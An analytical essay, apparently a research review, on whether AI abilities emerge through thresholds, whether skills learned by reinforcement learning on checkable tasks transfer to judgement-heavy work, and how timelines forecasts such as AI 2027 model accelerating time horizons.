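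Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the overall size of the network's weights. A network can fit the training data perfectly with large weights, but it does well on new data only when its overall weight size is in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights therefore memorises first and generalises after they have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced grokking on questions that require combining several real-world facts.

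Grokking shows that a model can start to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. It is a poor match for Amodei's argument, though, because the training set stays the same instead of getting broader.

### Jumps with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper gathers dozens of examples, mostly from others' published results, and plots performance against training compute.

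One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, at 13 billion parameters, and then began to succeed. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues add that better data can lower it.

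The charts also have few points. Berti and colleagues quote accuracy on three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. There is no model between the last two sizes, which differ 13-fold, so these results cannot show whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily across that gap.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. The effect is the same as in the earlier 100-step tasks, with digits in place of steps. Suppose an answer earns a point only if all five of its digits are right, and the model's loss on each digit starts at 1.6 and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The chance of getting one digit right is e^(−loss). If the digits are independent, the chance of getting all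 five right, shown in the last column, is that number to the fifth power.

| Relative size of model | Chance that one digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily as models get larger, but the score for whole answers stays low at first and then rises sharply. The smallest model would get about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would almost certainly score zero and appear to lack the ability.

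Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a smooth improvement, and when they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, the collection of tests from which many of the published examples came, over 92% of the emergent abilities identified were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice.

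Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling while accuracy was still near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete, partly because it couldn't be used to predict when accuracy would start to rise.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong digits can be a bad measure of arithmetic. A model that gives 2,724 for 4,237 + 5,487 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. The jump in usefulness is real for anyone who needs correct sums, even if the underlying ability grew smoothly. Schaeffer's point still helps forecasters, because they can use a smooth underlying measure to anticipate the jump.

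### Jumps that remain on smoother scores

Some jumps don't disappear when the scoring changes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on twelve datasets throughout training. They plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. Performance improved from the start on eight datasets. On the other four, exam questions and mathematics word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. One of these was MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, on which the models scored about 25% until then.

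Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option on the two sets of exam questions. This probability can change smoothly, but it stayed at the level of guessing until the same point. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found the threshold on MMLU when they used a continuous score. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't explain every case.

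Du's curves bend at a loss of 2.2, though, and scores then rise gradually as the loss falls further, rather than jumping. A small model can also pass this point by training on enough text, so the threshold doesn't depend on size alone. In a simple recall task, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) likewise found that models of different sizes acquired one ability at about the same loss. But Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with matching loss differed greatly in what they could do, so loss is not always a reliable guide to ability.

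For some problems, there is a mathematical reason to expect a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. That limit remains however the answers are scored. It is much harder to establish whether everyday tasks have such limits.

Berti and colleagues' survey describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it seems, because if models cross a threshold at a certain loss, those trained on different data will cross it at different sizes. Pooling thousands of them will then blend many sharp transitions into one gradual curve.

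The same survey covers an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026; a different Zhao from the one who studied failure rates). They trained 200–250 small models at each size on counting and addition, varying only the random starting point. Near the threshold, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size, but a developer who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck.

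Researchers still dispute how sudden emergent abilities are, as the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends trusting a claimed jump more if it persists when researchers use other scores or prompts and analyse easy and hard questions separately, and if someone can identify a change inside the model. Researchers have identified such a change for few of the abilities on Wei's original list. For small language models, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) provides intermediate evidence, reporting breaks that appear at the same time in several continuous measures of the text the models produce.

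### Jumps with the variety of tasks

The experiment closest to Amodei's claim uses linear regression, the problem in his house-price story. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how many different regression problems a transformer must see in training before it can solve new ones.

Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, which in the house example would be the effects of eight features on the price. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each with eight features and a slightly noisy price, and had to predict the price of the next house. The researchers trained the model on a fixed number of hidden lists, M, then tested it on lists it had never seen. Its weights did not change during the test, so it had to learn each new task from the examples it was given.

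There are two good strategies. A memorising model compares the examples with the M lists it has stored and predicts from those that fit best, which is ideal for familiar tasks and poor for new ones. A general model uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the list directly from the examples and works for any list. The researchers could calculate both strategies' predictions exactly and see which the transformer's predictions resembled.

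With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression and eventually nearly matched it. This change was smooth when the total amount of training stayed fixed. The threshold appeared when the researchers increased the number of examples per task. Between roughly 1,000 and 16,384 tasks, extra examples made the transformer more like the memoriser and worse at new tasks, but from 32,768 tasks on, they made it more like ridge regression and better at new tasks. The change therefore became sharper with more training, and Raventós and colleagues infer that it would be perfectly sharp with infinitely many examples per task.

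The model learned the general method even though memorising the tasks would have given it a slightly lower training loss. Too little training doesn't explain this result, because in the basic set-up the model was trained on 128 million sequences of examples, or about 4,000 for each of 32,768 tasks.

The number of tasks needed roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of features, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, whereas the number of possible tasks grows exponentially. If RL works the same way, developers could get broad generalisation from a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. The result also fits the story of GPT-1, since training on more fan fiction would have made the model better at fan fiction but not at much else.

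A follow-up paper, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), reports the same shift from memorising to generalising across several kinds of task and many experimental conditions. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) shows that the range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. Its tasks were points on a sphere, and the training tasks all came from a region around one pole. The transformer could solve tasks near the opposite pole only if the training region extended about 120 degrees from the first pole, well past the equator. Adding more tasks from a small region would not be enough.

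This makes the analogy with RL hard to apply, because nobody knows how to count tasks or measure how much of the range they cover. Raventós and colleagues say the same about language. The 2,313 environments in *AgentMercury* might count as thousands of different tasks, or as many versions of the single task of using business software.

Experiments with RL itself give mixed support. *Forge* (2026) trained language models on difficult optimisation problems and tested them on other kinds of work. Training on ten types of problem gave an average score of 53.6, compared with 53.0 for three types, even though the ten-type run had less than a third as much data per type. *Forge* presents this as striking evidence for variety, but a gain of 0.6 points is small, and a comparison of only two settings cannot show whether there is a threshold.

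*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) tests this more directly. It trained RL agents on one collection of tasks after another and varied how diverse each collection was. Diversity improved transfer between collections, as Amodei would expect. Over a longer sequence of collections, a little diversity helped the agents learn each new one, but a lot made learning harder.

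### Predicting a threshold before reaching it

Forecasters would like to predict a threshold while models are still below it, but past attempts are discouraging. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, a later model of the same general type as GPT-3, beat chance after being trained with about eight times as much compute.

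Snell and colleagues found a way to see some thresholds early. They took models too weak to do a task from a few examples and gave them extra training on that task, which is called fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models began to succeed. The researchers described performance as

performance = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which performance starts to rise, and A is how fast it rises after that. They measured how E moved as they reduced the fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to the few examples in a prompt to estimate when a model would pass the threshold without fine-tuning.

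They tested this on four benchmarks where the threshold was already known from larger models. The estimated E was always within 0.1 of the true value, and in some cases they could predict the threshold from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. A fourfold lead gives about ten months' warning if training compute grows 5x a year, or about 18 months if it grows 2.5x a year.

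The method requires a specific task with a set of training examples. No such dataset exists for generalisation across all office work, or for abilities nobody has thought to test. Du and colleagues, who found a shared threshold for four datasets, also warn that new thresholds may not appear at larger scales.

Raventós's experiment suggests that a developer could also keep the set of RL tasks fixed, train for longer and see whether performance on unfamiliar tasks rises or falls. A fall would suggest that the model is specialising and that the tasks are not varied enough. This check would show only which side of the threshold the developer was on, not how far away the threshold was. Still, the transformer began to beat the memoriser on new tasks at a little over 64 training tasks, far below the threshold, so there may be early signs of this kind of change.

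### One skill, general ability and the rate of progress

Nearly all of this evidence concerns jumps in single skills, such as modular division or three-digit addition. General ability can grow smoothly even if a model learns every skill suddenly, and it jumps only if the model learns many skills at once. Suppose a test covers 100 skills and models go suddenly from 0 to 100% on each one. If they learn ten new skills every year, the average score rises by ten points a year, with no sign of a threshold.

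Four of Du's twelve datasets shared a threshold, which is some evidence that skills can emerge together. But two of the four are exams, the other two are the same word problems in different languages, and the remaining eight datasets showed no threshold. Generalisation might be a better candidate for a shared threshold, because a model that learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples would improve at many things at once. Raventós's transformer learned to do this, but only for linear regression.

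Even a jump in general ability would not show that progress had become permanently faster. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, one kind of threshold could immediately multiply it by four and leave the doubling time unchanged. Another could add nothing at first but halve the doubling time to three and a half months. The table shows the horizon as a multiple of its value just before the threshold.

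| Months after the threshold | Old trend | Jump in level | Rise in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 28 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 42 | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |

After 14 months both thresholds give the same horizon, so somebody who measured only then could not tell them apart. By month 42 the horizons differ by a factor of 16. The jump in level brings every later milestone forward by 14 months, while the rise in rate brings each milestone forward by more than the one before it. Only the rise in rate supports the acceleration reading.

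The experiments above are evidence of changes in the level of performance. Once Raventós's transformer matches ridge regression, it has no room left to improve, because no method does better on average on that problem. Power's model stops improving at 100% accuracy. On Du's four datasets, the rate of improvement rises from zero at the threshold, but only on those datasets and only until the scores approach their ceilings.

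Generalisation could raise the rate of progress for a time. Imagine 1,000 kinds of office task and developers who can build RL environments for 50 of them a year. If training on one kind doesn't help with the others, models master 50 kinds a year. If it also teaches them four related kinds, they master 250 a year, and progress is five times as fast. After four years they have mastered all 1,000, and the speed-up ends. Its size depends on how far skills transfer in current models, and sustaining it would require another mechanism, such as AI that speeds up AI research.

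Amodei's own precedent doesn't show whether the rate would rise, because METR's series of time horizons begins with GPT-2 and has no earlier trend for comparison. After GPT-2, time horizons doubled every seven months until perhaps 2024. If RL repeats that history, we would naturally expect a step up followed by steady exponential growth, which is close to what Amodei described in February.

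## Whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work

RL needs a reward after every attempt, so it suits checkable tasks, which a program can score quickly and automatically. Contest mathematics and unit-tested programs qualify, but most office work doesn't. The arrival reading covers most cognitive work, so it depends on skills learned on checkable tasks carrying over to other work. If they don't, AI could reach expert level in mathematics and programming but stay far below it at choosing research projects or running a team. Someone could then correctly extend a trend in test scores and still get the date of arrival wrong.

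### What Amodei and Patel disagree about

Amodei's main technical doubt, though a small one, was whether skills learned on checkable tasks would carry over to other work. Patel took his emphasis on verification as a hint that he didn't really believe the models generalise, since people improve at work whether or not it can be checked. Amodei denied this, saying that he already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He gave no example in that exchange. In the failure he described, AI does all the checkable work and many of the skills carry over, but part of the remaining work stays out of reach. He added that the outcome was not binary.

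Patel doubted that checkable skills would be enough even for software engineering, because engineers also write long memos about where a project should go. Amodei thought such memos were part of running a company, though he agreed that engineers write design documents. A forecast that AI will soon "do software engineering" therefore depends on how much decision-making about a project counts as engineering.

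Amodei also gave a second answer to the objection that a general learner would not need a special environment for Excel. He said trained models do learn on the job, and adapt very well when they have a long context (the text a model can consult while it works). Patel then asked why companies build so many environments for tools such as Slack if models can already learn that way. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, which aimed for variety.

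The spending is weak evidence for either man's view. A company would build a spreadsheet environment if its models could not learn spreadsheets without one, but also if they could learn slowly without one and customers wanted reliable results now. A better test is whether practice in one environment improves performance in others, and researchers can run that test on openly available models.

### Why some work is hard to check

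Amodei's three examples of hard-to-verify work are hard to verify for different reasons. A mission to Mars has a clear outcome, but it comes years after the planning. The value of a discovery like CRISPR may also take years to become clear. Readers may never agree on how good a novel is, so waiting doesn't help much.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes more ordinary difficulties in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. The goal may change halfway through, and sometimes nobody has worked out what the task is.

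Developers can still train models on some of this work. Amodei mentioned RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. This takes more human effort than running a program, and the model learns to please the raters, who can be wrong. So if a company's new model writes better strategy memos, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from practice in mathematics or from training on people's ratings of memos.

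### From mathematics to other subjects

Controlled experiments avoid that problem because the researchers know what the model practised. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model.

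The researchers then gave the copies twelve tests, four of each kind. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Kind of test | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Other language tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

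(For RL on other reasoning, the paper prints an average of 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

RL on mathematics improved other reasoning almost as much as mathematics, but two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. If ACPBench is left out, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6% to 46.2%. The imitation copy's score on ACPBench rose to 68.6%. Because such different kinds of training produced similar jumps, it seems likely that the original model had already learned much of the material but didn't answer in the required form.

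Most of the gain on the other language tasks comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. Without it, the average gain on those tasks is about four points. On these more cautious figures, mathematics improved by 26 points and other reasoning by about ten, so the benefit shrinks as the tests become less like the training.

Huan and colleagues calculate a transfer index by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics and multiplying by 100. A score of 100 would mean that other abilities improved by the same proportion as mathematics. The RL copy scored about 80 for other reasoning and 29 for other language tasks. But relative gains give a lot of weight to tests on which the original model did very badly. Dropping two such tests, ACPBench and CoQA, cuts the scores to about 15 and 5.

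The comparison with imitation is more robust. The imitation copy lost about 25 points on the other language tasks, while the RL copy gained. The researchers also tested more than 20 reasoning models released by other developers. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other tasks, but those trained by RL carried over more than those trained by imitation.

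This is probably because RL changes a model less than imitation does. After RL, the model's word probabilities stayed closer to the original's. On mathematics problems, the words whose probabilities RL shifted most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the problem. Part of RL's advantage is therefore that the model forgets less of what it knew.

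All twelve tests have answer keys. The experiment shows that skills can carry over from one checkable subject to another, but Amodei's claim was about work that can't be checked.

Public benchmarks have the same limitation. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described striking gains in areas where answers are easy to verify. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% in less than a year. They warned that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use.

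### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them reliable

How far skills can spread also depends on what RL teaches. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL by giving them many attempts at each problem. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

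1 − (1 − p)^k

RL can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves each 5% of the time. RL raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

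Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts.

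Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's working on 25 very hard but solvable school mathematics questions and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. A wrong program also almost never passes all its tests by chance. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of, but had not taught them any fundamentally new kind.

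This could help with uncheckable work. Trying 128 times helps only if something can pick out the right answer, which uncheckable tasks lack. A manager who asks for a plan, for example, wants the first one to be good. If RL trains a model to choose its best line of reasoning more consistently, and that consistency carries over to uncheckable tasks, the model becomes more useful even though it can't do anything new.

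The result is more worrying for scientific discovery. A scientist can often accept many failed ideas if one works, so a model that has lost some of its rarer ideas may be worse at the most important part of the job.

The models in this study were small and had far less RL than commercial ones. Yue and colleagues suggest that more RL, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its original abilities if training follows a curriculum, usually a sequence from easier tasks to harder ones. A plausible reason is that when a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts earn the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Easier problems give the model partial skills that may make an occasional success on the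 hard ones possible. RL may therefore not always be limited to the original model's abilities, but a curriculum of problems with right answers would still leave open how much carries over to work without them.

### Time horizons in different fields

Another approach is to compare the pace of progress across fields, as METR did in July 2025 in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. In contest mathematics, science questions and programming, the leading models had 50% time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy.

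If two fields grow at the same rate, the weaker one follows the stronger after a fixed delay. With a doubling time of four months, a horizon that is 40 to 100 times shorter is 21 to 27 months behind. If the weaker field grows more slowly, the delay keeps increasing, and its forecast arrival is much later. For example, if its horizon doubles every 20 months while the stronger field's doubles every four, the ratio between them doubles every five months.

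Equal growth rates across fields would not prove that skills carry over, because companies may have trained their models in each field separately, or all the fields may have benefited from the same growth in compute. Even the fields in METR's comparison where models improved slowly have results that somebody can score, so the comparison does not show how fast models are improving at judgement.

### Tests of judgement

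METR designed its earlier tasks to require little judgement. Transformer quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring tends to reduce open-endedness and "the need for sensible value judgments". A straight line on METR's chart therefore shows steady progress on work that needs relatively little judgement.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some coding abilities, however, kept improving exponentially.

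Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended work didn't surprise him. He said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

The number of useful designs could stay at zero even if designs improved a lot, because "useful to METR" is an all-or-nothing score. An evaluation needs a good question, tasks that can answer it and scoring that a model can't cheat, and METR can't use a design that fails on any of these. A zero is even less informative when the sample is small. A model that produced a useful design a quarter of the time would still produce none in ten attempts about 6% of the time.

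The second task has a different weakness. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the correct score depends on someone's judgement. A model that disagrees with the experts may be mistaken or may have different standards.

METR also wrote in the title of its November post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned in a separate report on Anthropic that the company's index of capabilities measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that the index could also understate future progress if AI takes over more research tasks.

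The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, combines both kinds of work. Its result, a training time, is checkable, but finding a faster method takes ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to beat a method that volunteers had already improved 33-fold. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

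The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. He called one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 clever. This looks like partial success, unlike the zero in METR's other test, perhaps because the models could time each idea and discard the ones that failed.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) separates engineering from judgement within the same projects. AI agents were given open research questions that human researchers had already worked on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected the results of both projects. The study covers only two projects, and researchers who have answered a question themselves may prefer their own approach. Even so, it is the most direct evidence here that AI can do the checkable part of a research project well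 and still fail at the project.

How easily a task can be checked can't explain every weakness. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though code is usually easy to test. Familiarity with the task, access to the right tools and the number of steps required also matter.

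The same difficulty affects comparisons between benchmarks and workplaces. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks made of automatically scored tasks leave out the messiness of real work. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the tasks AI can do inside OpenAI and Google are respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmarks imply. But experts in a field can finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people whose times METR uses, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. If that explains a factor of ten, messiness and everything else explain the remaining factor of three or four. At a four-month doubling time, that is only seven or eight months of progress. Naam also says the gap is widening, which would be a bigger problem for forecasts than its present size.

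### A threshold, a gradual spread or a lasting gap

We see no sign in these results that models have already crossed a general threshold. If they had, we would expect practice on checkable tasks to help with most kinds of work, including judgement. Instead, Huan's model gained less the further the tests were from mathematics, and much more capable models still failed METR's judgement tasks. In *Forge*, training on more types of problem barely helped with other work.

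The evidence best fits a gradual and uneven spread of skills, with a large gap where judgement matters most. The evidence on whether that gap will last is weaker. The finding that no design is useful describes models in late 2026, and showing that the gap is permanent would require evidence that scores have stopped improving or are falling further behind. Amodei may be right that some skills already carry over to uncheckable work, but the published experiments mostly show transfer between tasks that have right answers.

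The three possibilities predict different results as models improve on checkable tasks.

| Possibility | Scores on judgement tasks | Delay behind checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Little change, then large gains on many tasks at once | Shrinks suddenly |
| Gradual spread | Steady gains | Stays the same or shrinks slowly |
| Lasting gap | Small gains that fade | Keeps growing |

An experiment could distinguish more directly between a gradual spread of skills, a threshold and a lasting gap. Researchers would take copies of one model and train each by RL on 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of checkable task, keeping the total amount of training the same. They would then give every copy judgement tasks that none had practised and mix its work with work by people. Experts would grade everything on a scale, rather than pass or fail, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it.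 If grades rose steadily with the variety of training, that would support a gradual spread. A sharp rise between 100 and 1,000 kinds, across unrelated judgement tasks, would be good evidence of a threshold. Flat grades would support a lasting gap, at least up to 1,000 kinds.

Better scores on judgement tasks would not show whether commercial models' skills carry over from checkable tasks, because companies can also train models on human ratings of judgement tasks. Such training would still bring the AI that Amodei forecasts closer, but probably more slowly than he expects, because companies would have to collect ratings for each new kind of work. Patel made a similar complaint about companies building a new training environment for each piece of software.

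## How forecasts turn a threshold into faster progress

A jump in general ability would leave AI's doubling time unchanged, so forecasters who expect lasting acceleration need a further mechanism. One possibility is that long tasks stop being much harder than slightly shorter ones, so each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. Another is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI 2027, an influential scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies on both.

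### When each doubling is easier than the last

The model behind the scenario comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, then estimates when time horizons would reach the length a superhuman coder needs.

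Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower. Nikola Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In their superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, infinitely many of them fit into

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The table follows this curve from a horizon of 15 minutes, with 2,000 working hours in a year.

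| Doublings | Months elapsed | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.1 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 35.1 | 131 working years |
| 30 | 38.3 | 134,000 working years |

Nobody has a use for a 134,000-year project, so the last rows make sense only if they mean that task length is no longer an obstacle.

This idea is based on how people handle long tasks. Somebody who can run a two-year project already has most of the skills for a four-year one, such as planning, keeping records and noticing mistakes, so human ability has no obvious cut-off at any length. For an AI to match people on tasks of every length by some definite date, its horizon has to grow faster than any exponential before then. Lifland and Jurkovic make a milder version of the point, suggesting that for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They add that this may not apply to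 AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

Saying that people have no fixed horizon is also a simplification. In METR's data, people succeed less often on longer tasks, though their success rate falls more slowly than an AI's.

Their other reason was that METR's horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with every seven months overall since 2019. They acknowledged that few data points supported the faster rate. A single switch to a faster exponential, for instance because companies had begun to scale up RL, would explain those points just as well.

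A time horizon can even become infinite without a dramatic change in the AI. Suppose developers cut an AI's error rate by a tenth of a percentage point a month, from 1% of steps to zero. Its accuracy rises steadily from 99% to 100%, but its 50% horizon becomes infinite after ten months, when the mistakes stop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares such cases to singularities in physics that disappear when the coordinates are changed. An AI with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would complete that kind of task perfectly at any length, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

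### How much the forecast depends on the shape

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on tasks like METR's, whereas Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The next table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon from March 2025 if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. It leaves out any help from AI with research and the model's smaller adjustments for cost and unreleased systems.

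| Shape of growth | Years to a six-week horizon | Years to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| All doublings equal | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 5.9 | 14.0 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the choice of target horizon hardly changes the forecast date, because the curve passes through all the long horizons in its last few months. The starting point hardly matters either. If the horizon in March 2025 had been a thousand times shorter, less than a second, the ten-year horizon would have arrived 45 months later under exponential growth but only about five months later under superexponential growth. It is hard to believe that an AI that could barely manage one-second tasks would be only five months further from superhuman coding than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was. A defender could reasonably answer that a weaker AI would have had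 a longer first doubling, but then the forecast depends heavily on an estimate of the current doubling time, which came from a few models.

In 2025 the blogger titotal examined the model piece by piece in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One complaint was that even the case labelled "exponential" sped up, because the model also assumed that AI would accelerate research. Another was that the model was too complicated.

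AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded important limitations and "a few outright errors". Addressing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029. The reply still defended the modelling, arguing that the alternative was intuition alone and that war games about an invasion of Taiwan are useful even though nobody can predict how the war would go.

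Such a model can easily exaggerate the speedup, as one coding error showed. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the speedup halfway to that point to be 1.87, but their code produced 3.06. They estimate that the error moved the median forecast by about nine months.

The corrections were to the code and some of the inputs, and could not show whether doublings get easier. In Moss's later fits, straight and upward-bending curves predicted METR's results about equally well, which suggests that the horizon data can't show this yet either.

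### From time horizons to coding speed

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model that December and put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, mainly because it treated AI's help with research differently. The new model kept a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that changing this setting alone could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's alternative has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33.

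In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the forecasters had come to share some of METR's worry. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added that disagreement about the curve's shape can lead to vastly different dates.

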